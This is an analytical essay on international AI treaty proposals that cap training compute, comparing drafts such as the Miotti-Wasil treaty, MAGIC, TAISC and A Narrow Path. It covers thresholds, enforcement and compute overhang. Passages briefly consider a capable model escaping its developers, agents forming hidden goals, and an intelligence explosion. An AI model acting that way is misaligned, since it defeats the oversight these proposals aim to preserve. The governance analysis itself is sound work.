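The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Yi Zeng, a Chinese specialist in AI governance who had recently briefed the UN Security Council; Bart Selman, a former president of the main American AI association; and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute also signed, as did Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture; Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind; and Luke Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board.

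Their signatures are weaker evidence of support for a falling cap than they look. No one quoted in the press release mentioned lowering the limit. Bengio wanted governments to agree that companies designing systems beyond some level of compute "should be demonstrably safe". A developer could still train above that level after proving safety, so his rule is closer to a reporting threshold with heavy duties than to a ban. Marcus began with "No letter is perfect" and praised the CERN proposal, which he had been making since 2017. Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat, endorsed negotiations by analogy with the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

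The letter had no numbers and did not describe the procedure for lowering the thresholds. Bilge gave numbers in a separate treaty blueprint, which has a tiered cap.

### The draft treaty of Miotti and Wasil

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil then published a complete legal text, the "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", in November 2023. It has fourteen articles, and its main provision is what they call a global compute cap. A version of the paper dated September 2025 lists Miotti as the sole author.

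Article II sets two thresholds. States would prohibit AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military use. Anyone who develops or uses a system between that and the Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP, would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, estimates of the probability of an accident, predictions of dangerous capabilities, and third-party audits. Oversight therefore starts at 10^21 FLOP, the figure that reviews of treaty proposals usually list for Miotti and Wasil, and the ban starts at 10^24, the level MIRI chose two years later.

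A separate paragraph of Article II would prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The ban would still apply if training methods improved faster than the cap fell. But the draft has no test for "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", so states would have to agree on whether a model had reached that level, probably after somebody had built it.

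Article I of the draft defines a FLOP as a single-precision operation, meaning one on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do much of their training arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which are less precise but faster. The draft has no rule for converting these operations into 32-bit ones, so a company could argue that most of its run did not count. Lawyers could fix this gap quickly, but it matters because the treaty consists mainly of one numerical limit.

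### What the draft would have banned

When Miotti and Wasil published the draft, GPT-4 had been out for eight months. Its estimated training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is 21 times the Moratorium Threshold. Article II covers the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold and does not exempt existing ones. Read literally, the draft would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 within 60 days of the second ratification if the United States had been one of the first two states to ratify.

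Later models exceed the threshold by more. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, gives an estimate of 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, which is 464 times the threshold. The estimate is based on how long xAI trained on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has also identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

Models that anyone can download would have fared better at first. In a survey of 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI found that almost half had published weights. Most of these had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, so they would have stayed legal, with safeguards. But users as well as developers would have had to show those safeguards, including, in principle, a student running one of these models on a university computer. The same would have applied to anyone running GPT-2, now mainly a teaching example, because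 it used more than 10^21 FLOP.

The wording also causes a problem when the cap falls, because the ban on possession would then apply to older models too. The draft has no schedule for lowering the cap, so the table uses an illustrative one in which states cut the Moratorium Threshold to a third of its previous level every year, to match a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Status when the treaty starts | Status as the cap falls |
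|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.3–5 × 10^21 | Legal with safeguards | Banned at the fifth or sixth cut |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Legal with safeguards | Banned at the second cut |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Banned | Banned |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Banned | Banned |
| Grok-3 | 4.64 × 10^26 | Banned | Banned |

Applying a lowered cap to existing models makes little sense as safety policy. The cap falls to offset better training methods, but a finished model gains nothing from those beyond what users can add with better prompts or some fine-tuning. GPT-3 would be about as dangerous after the second cut as before it. Officials could fix this by applying each year's cap only to training runs that start that year and keeping older models under the cap that applied when they were trained. They would then need to know when a model was trained as well as how much compute it took, which is harder to establish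 for a file that people have been copying for years.

### Who could lower the cap

Miotti and Wasil write in their summary of the treaty that the thresholds must come down over time, but the articles are weaker. Article III provides for a conference in Geneva one year after the treaty takes effect, and at least once a year after that, "to review the Moratorium Threshold". The parties would recognise that the thresholds are imperfect proxies and that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, partly because of better algorithms and new prompting techniques. But this recognition would not commit them to changing the threshold, so they could leave it the same at every review and still comply fully with Article III.

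Article I defines "algorithmic improvement" as advances that either reduce the resources needed to develop advanced AI or improve its capabilities, but the treaty never uses the term again. The definition would be a good basis for a rule, for example that the threshold must fall each year by the measured improvement.

Two other articles deal with changes to the thresholds, and they don't fit together well. Under Article X, the yearly conference would "discuss possible changes" to both thresholds. Under Article VI, an international agency would be "responsible for adjusting" them. The treaty does not create this agency. The parties only promise to negotiate in good faith towards creating one, with no deadline. The agency still sounds like the better choice, since its technical staff could adjust the thresholds every few months without a diplomatic conference.

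Until they succeeded, a change would depend on the conference, but the draft has no voting rule or amendment procedure. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A government that wanted to keep training at 10^24 FLOP could therefore refuse the lower number and stay within the treaty. One counter-argument is that Article II sets the thresholds only "initially", implying that later ones will replace them.

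The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, solved this problem by letting a two-thirds vote of its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. Such changes bind every party without a new ratification. A compute treaty could copy this. It could also set a default, such as cutting the cap to a third of its level every year unless the conference votes for a different figure. A deadlock would then lower the cap, whereas under the draft as written a deadlock freezes the cap, which in effect loosens it as algorithms improve. A default schedule brings back the danger of misjudging how fast methods improve, but the conference could correct that each year.

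If the treaty had taken effect when Miotti and Wasil published it and the Geneva conferences had then failed to agree, threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency would have steadily weakened the cap. By November 2026, the largest legal run, at 10^24 FLOP, would match what 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP achieved at the start, which is more than GPT-4 used. Developers could then legally train a new model at least as good as GPT-4, which the cap was low enough to ban. Under the faster estimates of progress, this would have happened within two years.

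Article XI preserves each state's right to regulate systems below the treaty's thresholds, so any government could set a lower national cap without waiting for the conference to agree. But it would bear the burden alone, which is the problem a treaty is supposed to solve.

### Enforcing the cap and lifting it

Two articles would help states catch a run that breaks the cap. Article IV would have them prepare and regularly test emergency plans, including the ability to stop a training run before or just after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold and to cut off access to a dangerous model. Article V would have them report the amounts and locations of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" in enough detail for others to verify the reports and detect secret sites. They would also negotiate a protocol for independent inspectors.

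The draft defines advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second reaches 10^21 FLOP in about a month, so almost every modern AI chip would qualify. The draft leaves open how many of these chips make a large concentration. About eighty chips of that speed could exceed the Moratorium Threshold in a year, which gives a rough upper limit for the treaty's first year. That limit would have to fall along with the cap.

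The draft contains no penalties. States would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto a response, and would settle disputes by negotiation. This makes the draft much easier to sign than a treaty enforced by airstrikes, which Yudkowsky has proposed, but a state that found a forbidden cluster in an American or Chinese data centre could only complain.

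The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other countries. The lower threshold would let willing states start early, but the first two members could be countries without large data centres, in which case the compute cap would change nothing. The withdrawal clause closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. Members could leave on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised their supreme interests. An obvious example would be a rival outside the treaty having a much better model.

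Under Article VI, the Moratorium Threshold also "may be lifted" if the agency acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The draft does not specify what evidence would count, who would judge it, or whether lifting means removing the threshold or only raising it. The evidence also concerns the agency's own ability, but lifting the threshold would loosen the limit on everyone, including companies that might not be able to build superintelligence safely.

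Even if the agency produced its evidence about human-level AI and the compute cap were lifted, states would still have to prohibit such AI, because Article II bans it in a separate paragraph that Article VI does not cover. Miotti and Wasil surely meant the two prohibitions to end together, since the preamble accepts the creation of such systems once the international community is confident of controlling them. The treaty would need another sentence to end both.

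### Comments on the draft

Wasil posted the text on two online forums and invited others to strengthen it, describe the compute limits in more detail and suggest other routes to a global cap. Few people commented. One reader pointed out that the text does not define "large concentrations" and that the reporting duty would need a definition to be useful. The reader also wondered whether the promise to distribute the benefits of AI globally might make some countries less willing to join, and asked what the promise to negotiate an end to the AI arms race "might actually entail". Nobody replied to these points in the forum thread.

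The first comment was right about the definition, and the arithmetic above suggests how much depends on it. The worry about sharing benefits is harder to judge. The countries with the leading laboratories would give up the most and might resent promising to share what remained. Other countries would have little reason to help enforce the cap without something in return, which is presumably why the clause is there.

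A companion policy paper had suggested exempting a multinational laboratory from the cap. A second commenter noted that the draft leaves out this exemption and called such an exemption "a very bad idea".

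## Tiered limits and a single international laboratory

The exemption this commenter objected to is part of the tiered cap. A tiered cap usually also has a middle range of training compute, below the level reserved for the joint laboratory, where developers need a licence or have to show that their model is safe. A treaty with this kind of cap could leave most AI work unrestricted and keep companies from developing the most dangerous models, while still letting the laboratory study them.

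### The first two blueprints

Tolga Bilge, who led the aitreaty.org letter, proposed specific compute limits for this design in his 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). According to Scholefield and colleagues, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop all models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could train one above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also do safety research, including work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend.

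Both levels were low even in 2023. A company's training run could have used at most a third of GPT-3's compute, and the laboratory's about a fifth more than GPT-4's. The laboratory could have studied models like GPT-4 but not trained a much larger successor. These limits make TAISC the most cautious of the tiered drafts with stated numbers, provided that the upper level falls too. If the upper level stayed fixed while methods improved threefold a year, a run at that level in late 2026 would have about thirty times GPT-4's effective compute. Bilge presumably wanted both levels to fall, since *Urging an International AI Treaty*, the forum version of his group's letter, calls for a procedure to lower the thresholds in general.

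In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Wasil list the blueprint, along with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, as a source of principles for their own treaty draft.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory with much more freedom than Bilge's. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models above 10^24 FLOP, and the paper sets no ceiling on its training compute.

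Supporters of a single laboratory argue for a monopoly in three steps. A model can gain abilities quickly during training, so an auditor who examines the finished model may be too late. Inspectors therefore need to watch the training run itself and be able to abort it. They think this constant supervision requires one central facility and a ban on advanced training everywhere else. The third step doesn't follow from the other two, since inspectors could work in several laboratories at once. Hausenloy and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, with some loss of security and control.

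To enforce the monopoly, member states would order cloud companies to refuse training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues say this needs no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. But this rule would not cover developers who own their data centres, as xAI does. For the longer term, the paper suggests a register of advanced chips, plus export controls on states that stay out or break the rules.

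MAGIC's own work would start with models about as capable as GPT-4. Its researchers would look for designs that people can understand and keep within known bounds. They would first try to build a provably safe model that matched existing abilities before moving slowly to more capable ones. If they could not prove a model safe, they would pause until there was a breakthrough, although Hausenloy and colleagues leave open what would count as proof and who would check it.

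Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that safer designs may be less capable and that one central laboratory may make slower progress than many independent groups. They also note that if MAGIC's safety research produced a way to get the same ability from a smaller model and the method leaked, others could use it to make the largest existing models much more capable. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its research before sharing it, even with member states. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the 10^24 threshold as algorithms improve, and like Barnett they accept that compute may eventually stop being a useful measure. They did not assess whether states would agree to the proposal.

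### Who would move the levels

Later that October, shortly before the British summit, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) made MAGIC part of a broader plan. Like Miotti and Wasil's treaty draft, the plan has a moratorium threshold and a danger threshold, but it would exempt MAGIC from the moratorium threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. Between the two thresholds, companies would answer to national regulators that MAGIC had certified, and they would have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Miotti and Wasil wanted to reverse the burden of proof in the voluntary policies that AI companies were then adopting, which let development continue until tests found a dangerous ability.

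How much the middle tier permits depends on that burden. Miotti and Wasil give examples of evidence that might meet it, such as a convincing case that a model cannot deceive people on its own, or proof that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. They admit that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. Until they do, a strict regulator would have to refuse every application, and the ban would in effect start at the danger threshold. *Taking control* gives no figure for this threshold. If it were the treaty draft's 10^21 FLOP, the effective ban would start below the training compute of GPT-2.

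MAGIC itself would update the moratorium threshold to account for new techniques. A lower threshold bans more runs, so setting it too low would delay safe development, while setting it too high could let AGI emerge outside MAGIC. Miotti and Wasil swap "too low" and "too high" when they explain this trade-off. Their meaning is clear, but the plan has no other rule about which way the threshold should move. Their draft statement for the summit would have governments promise to revise the limit "to account for advances in the technology", which would allow them to raise or lower it.

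The plan's weakest point is how many jobs it gives to one body. MAGIC would set the threshold, enforce it against everyone else, train models above it and, together with world leaders, judge whether its own models were safe. Miotti and Wasil cite the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example of a regulator with a fixed limit on risk. Congress created it in the 1970s by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An independent inspectorate would solve much of the same problem at MAGIC.

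Miotti and Wasil hoped that the United States or Britain would impose a national cap at once and that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the summit. They graded possible summit outcomes as insufficient, adequate or excellent. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but is insufficient by their grading because it sets no limit on scaling and does not require developers to prove safety first.

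They also cited polls as evidence of public support. In a British poll that ControlAI commissioned, 78% supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, and 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". MAGIC could eventually build such AI if its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe, so the second result supports the ban on companies better than it supports MAGIC's exemption.

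### Limits on speed

Miotti and Bilge, who had written separate drafts in 2023, wrote *A Narrow Path* with Dave Kasten and James Newport. ControlAI published it in October 2024. Its first phase aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, states would build international institutions stable enough to survive their rivalries, and in the third, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. The plan again includes a joint laboratory, now called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD).

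*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. For a 2025 version of Miotti and colleagues' plan, it lists regulation from 10^25 FLOP and the strictest rules from 10^27. The corresponding levels in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty draft were 10^21 and 10^24. Miotti had argued that the levels must fall over time, but within two years the lower one rose ten-thousandfold and the upper one a thousandfold. Perhaps he and his co-authors thought governments were unlikely to outlaw products that millions of people already used. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, would fall just under the upper level, so the strictest rules would apply mainly to models larger than any known today.

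The newer plan also sets levels for computing speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s). ControlAI's brief for British lawmakers would require cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s to hold a compute licence, track their hardware and check who their customers are. Its brief for lawmakers in any country describes a licence for training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, for which developers must present detailed plans for reducing risks. A third licence would cover changes to an already licensed model, with automatic approval if they don't make it significantly more capable. This would help with post-training, which a compute count measures badly, but somebody would still have to judge whether a gain was significant.

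The speed level makes the limit on total training compute easier to enforce. A site that performs 10^17 FLOP/s needs a little over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer who wants to train a model with that much compute sooner has to use a faster site, which needs a licence. At the upper speed level, 10^19 FLOP/s, a site would also need about three years to reach the upper total of 10^27 FLOP.

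Finding an unlicensed site would be harder. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so about a hundred of them reach the licence level. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site at the plan's upper speed level would be about that size, but one at the licence level would be a hundred times smaller. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on records of who owns the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

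On LessWrong, a reader of *A Narrow Path* questioned its emergency plans, under which a compute provider or developer would shut down a dangerous model. The reader feared that these companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them a lot of money, and suggested giving the "kill switch" to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if officials used it needlessly.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting how fast finished models run as well as how much compute is used to train them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the levels in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP of total training compute, and 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s for running models. The speed limit would make it harder to get around the training limit by running a smaller model on a very large cluster.

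Aguirre also counts training compute more broadly than most, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the work of any other model whose output went into the training data. The total for a model distilled from a larger one would therefore include the compute behind the larger model. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is stricter under this count than under a count of the final run alone, and Astra might exceed it. The count goes back along this chain until it reaches input that a person significantly changed. Companies would probably test that rule, for example by paying people to edit machine-written textbooks and claiming that the count restarts there.

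His plan is weaker at detecting hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say it includes tracking of chip production, a register of chip locations and cryptographic proof of what developers trained, but none of the methods they list for finding secret sites. *A Narrow Path* does include satellites, aerial surveillance and checks on power use.

### Levels of risk instead of compute

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) proposes a treaty with tiers based on risk. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and wanted the treaty to cover the global sharing of AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Scholefield and colleagues report that, under the treaty, only an international joint laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable"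 level until adequate ways to control them existed.

Nobody would need to lower these levels as algorithms improved, because a more dangerous model would move into a higher tier whatever its compute. But officials cannot test a model before it is trained, and Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording the prompts can significantly change even a finished model's results. Officials would probably still need a compute threshold as a first filter, and they would have to revise it like the others.

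| Proposal | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| TAISC (2023) | 10^23 FLOP: joint laboratory only | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP: nobody |
| MAGIC (2023) | No figure: national oversight | 10^24 FLOP: MAGIC only |
| *Taking control* (2023) | No figure: proof of safety | 10^24 FLOP: MAGIC only |
| Framework convention (2024) | "Tolerable" risk: joint laboratory only | "Unacceptable" risk: nobody, until controls exist |
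| *A Narrow Path* (2024, levels from 2025) | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s: regulation | 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s: strictest rules |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s: regulation | 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s: strictest rules |

### Whether a joint laboratory should be exempt

Supporters and critics of an exempt laboratory agree that nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely. The critics argue that the danger comes from the model, whether a company, an army or an international body trains it, so a training run too dangerous for OpenAI is also too dangerous for MAGIC. The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty likewise has no exempt laboratory.

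The critics' second premise is only partly true. Two teams that train the same model face the same dangers from it, and MAGIC's guards and background checks would mainly prevent theft. But a laboratory without competitors could abort a run, spend a year on tests and keep the model off the internet, all of which would be hard for a company in a race. The same run would therefore be less risky at MAGIC. How much less risky depends on whether a very capable model could escape from a careful team, which nobody can safely test.

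The commenter on the treaty draft also argued that if the cap is low enough to cross safely, states will want to cross it for their own projects, and if it is high enough that crossing it might be fatal, MAGIC shouldn't cross it either. But there may be a wide range between a cautious cap and the point where danger begins. Since 2023, developers have exceeded 10^24 FLOP by a factor of nearly a thousand without the catastrophe that the cap's supporters fear. A joint laboratory could explore this range more carefully than competing companies would, and could share the results with states that want access to it. TAISC suits this argument best because it also limits how far the laboratory may go, whereas MAGIC has no ceiling and depends entirely on its standard of proof.

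Supporters of the exemption reply that somebody has to do research above the cap to learn when the cap can end. This is true of some of the research. MAGIC's first task would be to build a safe equivalent of models that already existed, and since GPT-4 took 21 times the proposed cap, the laboratory would need an exemption even for that. But an exemption up to the size of the largest existing models would be enough for this task. Testing whether the methods that control such a model also work on a much more capable one would eventually require building one. This is a good argument for letting member states raise the laboratory's ceiling later, when it has results to show, but it doesn't justify having no ceiling at the start.

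Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that the laboratory gives states a reason to join, because countries with no chance of leading in AI would gain influence over the technology and a share of its benefits. They expect the first benefits to be scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But the treaty would not restrict such specialised systems, so countries could develop them without MAGIC. The benefits of powerful general-purpose AI, which only MAGIC could provide, would come last and might take decades.

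The offer is least attractive to the countries whose participation matters most. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, so the United States would give up a large lead in exchange for a share in a joint project. Miotti and Wasil would also use export controls on chips and other sanctions to persuade states to join, but these would have little effect on the United States, which controls most of the supply. The offer could still help enforcement by bringing in smaller states, leaving fewer places to hide a forbidden data centre.

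The Oxford Martin plan would appeal to such states for a different reason. "Bridge powers", countries outside the leading group, would build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty and competitiveness. Their laboratory would have no monopoly, so it would add a competitor to the race that MAGIC is meant to end.

The forum post *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that governments can start negotiating before anyone has settled the technical details. When a reader pointed to MIRI's finished draft, the poster replied that such texts "won't go anywhere" and would not determine what a real treaty contained.

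The closest historical precedent, the Baruch Plan, also failed. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Negotiations over MAGIC would face a similar dispute about who moves first, because the leading countries would have to stop their companies before the laboratory had anything to share.

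## Limits that rise in steps

A rising cap restricts the leading countries less than a monopoly does, because their companies could keep training larger models, though more slowly than without a treaty. The increases can follow fixed dates or depend on safety judgements. No well-known treaty draft appears to contain a timetable of rising limits. The most detailed timetable is in a forum post whose author did not propose a treaty.

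### A timetable for larger models

Cleo Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023), published in the same week as Yudkowsky's TIME article, proposed that the largest training runs should grow by no more than 58% a year from 2020 to 2050, instead of the recent fivefold a year. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs is a factor of about 1.58. The post lists a limit for every year, starting from 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and reaching 10^25 FLOP in 2027, 10^26 in 2032 and 10^27 in 2037.

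By Nardo's estimate of its training compute, GPT-4 was already over the target when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The target would not have allowed a model that size until March 2029, so it would have banned anything larger for six years. Nardo thought this would do little harm, because society needs five to ten years to adjust to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT.

Nardo wanted a goal that people with different policies and motives could share, like the 2°C limit on global warming in the Paris Agreement, but suggested no way to enforce it. Nardo fixed the start of the timetable at 1 January 2022 because, if it started from the level on the day of the talks, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying the talks.

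The proposed measure, the "effective training footprint", counts every operation used to train a model from its random starting values, including those used to train the base model when a developer fine-tunes it. When a major innovation reduces the compute needed for a given ability, officials multiply the footprint by the same factor, so the limit applies to effective compute. Nardo wants this limit to rise while the permitted number of FLOP falls. If methods improve threefold a year and officials count all of that improvement, a limit that grows 1.58-fold a year in effective compute reduces the permitted FLOP to about 53% of the previous year's level (1.58 ÷ 3).

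The limit's effect depends heavily on how officials interpret the word "major". If they ignored gradual improvements, effective compute at the limit would grow by about 4.8× a year instead of 1.58×. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, would become legal around 2037 if they counted only operations, and around 2046 if they also counted threefold yearly gains since 2022. Progress would be very slow under the stricter count. A jump like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take about seven years, based on the slope that Epoch AI estimated from Meta's Llama models.

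Commenters on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* suggested adjusting the limit with a basket of benchmarks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation, and Nardo liked the idea. One reader doubted that anyone would accept a starting point before GPT-4, since everyone but OpenAI would be a "2nd-class" developer until 2029. Nardo replied that the nuclear treaties had worked despite letting some countries keep their weapons. Another reader preferred a moratorium until scientists understood AI better, and pointed out that climate targets don't include a fixed temperature increase per decade. This is a good objection to any timetable, because nobody can tell from the date whether the next model is safe.

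### A threshold that follows safety judgements

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank then called the International Center for Future Generations, wrote *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* for the May 2024 summit in Seoul. CFG asked governments to treat models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more as high-risk. It calls this level the "unknown frontier" and wants it raised if models at or above it eventually prove safe.

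The number is a reporting threshold in the broad sense, meaning that it triggers duties, because developers could still train above it. CFG would prohibit them only from open-sourcing the result, which means publishing its source code and weights. CFG also proposes a ban on developing "long-term planning agents", AI systems that pursue complex strategies and may form goals their makers can't see. That ban has no compute threshold and would last until developers knew how to build such agents transparently and under full control.

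CFG's rule for raising its compute threshold works only because developers may train models above it. If the threshold were a cap, officials would have no models above it to judge, so it would never rise. Under a treaty with both a cap and increases based on safety, officials would have to judge models just below the cap and infer that somewhat larger ones are safe, or exempt a laboratory so it could build the larger ones.

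CFG does not specify who would make the judgement or what would count as safe. This matters for GPT-4, whose estimated training compute is twice the threshold and which had been on sale for more than a year by the time of the summit. If governments had considered GPT-4 safe, CFG's rule would have raised the threshold before it took effect. If they had not, it is unclear what further evidence they would have needed.

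The main text also contradicts the note by calling for officials to lower the threshold periodically as algorithms and hardware improve. The two instructions are compatible if the threshold is measured in effective compute. Suppose officials judge models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP safe and raise the threshold to that level, and training methods then become three times as efficient each year. Two years later, a run of about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP would produce an equally capable model. Officials would have to lower the threshold to that level, below CFG's starting point, unless they had judged more capable models safe in the meantime.

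### Compute overhang

Supporters of rising caps often argue that a complete halt would make AI more dangerous once the halt ended. During the halt, companies would keep accumulating chips and researchers would keep improving methods, a buildup called a compute overhang. Developers would then use both at once, and the sudden jump would be harder to survive than the same progress spread over years.

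Chips would accumulate because companies also need them to run finished models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grows 2.3× a year. Some commenters on Nardo's post assumed much less, one of them 15–20% a year, and others compared the target with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. But companies also buy more chips each year, so even a cap that rose by 58% a year would fall behind the hardware. A treaty could prevent this by limiting chip production, but that would affect AI users as well as developers.

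The premise about methods is weaker if algorithmic progress depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use a measure from METR, a research nonprofit, called the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with 50% success. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They conclude that if spending on compute also drives better algorithms, the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute, so slower compute growth would slow both algorithmic progress and growth in the time horizon. They call their experimental evidence for this limited.

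Their model is a weaker reply to the overhang argument than it first appears, because a cap on single training runs still lets developers use a growing stock of chips for thousands of smaller experiments, which could keep producing better methods. The reply is much stronger for a treaty that limits the chips themselves.

If a halt lasts four years while chip capacity grows 2.5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, developers will have (2.5 × 3)^4, or about 3,200, times as much effective compute available at the end as at the start. If algorithmic progress also stops, they will have only 2.5^4, or about 39, times as much.

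The sudden jump also depends on how the halt ends. Governments could release the overhang gradually, for example by letting effective compute at the cap grow tenfold a year. Clearing a 3,200× overhang would then take about 3.5 years if chips and methods did not improve further. If they kept improving 7.5-fold a year, as before, the overhang would shrink by a factor of only about 1.33 a year (10 ÷ 7.5) and take about 28 years to clear.

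| What grew during the four-year halt | Overhang at the end | Time to release it at 10× a year, if growth stops | Time to release it at 10× a year, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 3,200× | 3.5 years | 28 years |
| Algorithms only | 81× | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| Chips only | 39× | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |

To clear the largest overhang within five years while growth continued, the cap would have to rise about 38× a year, much faster than the industry scaled up without a cap. A gradual exit from a long halt is therefore realistic only if the treaty has restrained chips, research or both. Even if the cap had started rising earlier, with effective compute at the cap growing by 58% a year during those four years as Nardo proposed, developers would still have had an overhang of about 500×.

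No release schedule helps if the treaty collapses, because whoever breaks it won't follow the schedule. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much a collapse could speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. It uses a figure from another group's forecast, that ten times more compute would make the explosion about five times faster. At that rate, the 39× compute in the example would make it about thirteen times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take four weeks.

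Speed may not be what makes such an explosion dangerous. One reviewer of Plan A, the proposal that Forethought criticises, thinks the risk depends more on how much people know about controlling AI when the explosion starts. A halt gives them time to learn, which could outweigh the extra speed. Forethought accepts that the overhang matters little to someone who thinks an explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. It matters much more to someone who puts the ordinary risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion.

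### Plan A

In November 2025, several commenters on MIRI's draft agreement preferred an alternative they called Plan A, or a controlled takeoff, in which developers keep building more capable AI as long as they can control it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published what is probably the finished version of Plan A in 2026. According to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it. Lifland had also helped write the aitreaty.org letter.

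AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a story about what governments should do, in which American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Software progress mostly pauses from about 2030, but AI still becomes more capable, chiefly because developers train it with growing amounts of compute. Around 2035, it matches top human experts at almost all tasks, and the countries pause again. They go on to superintelligence only once they are confident that they can align it, which happens in 2040 in the story. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, add that this second pause may last indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

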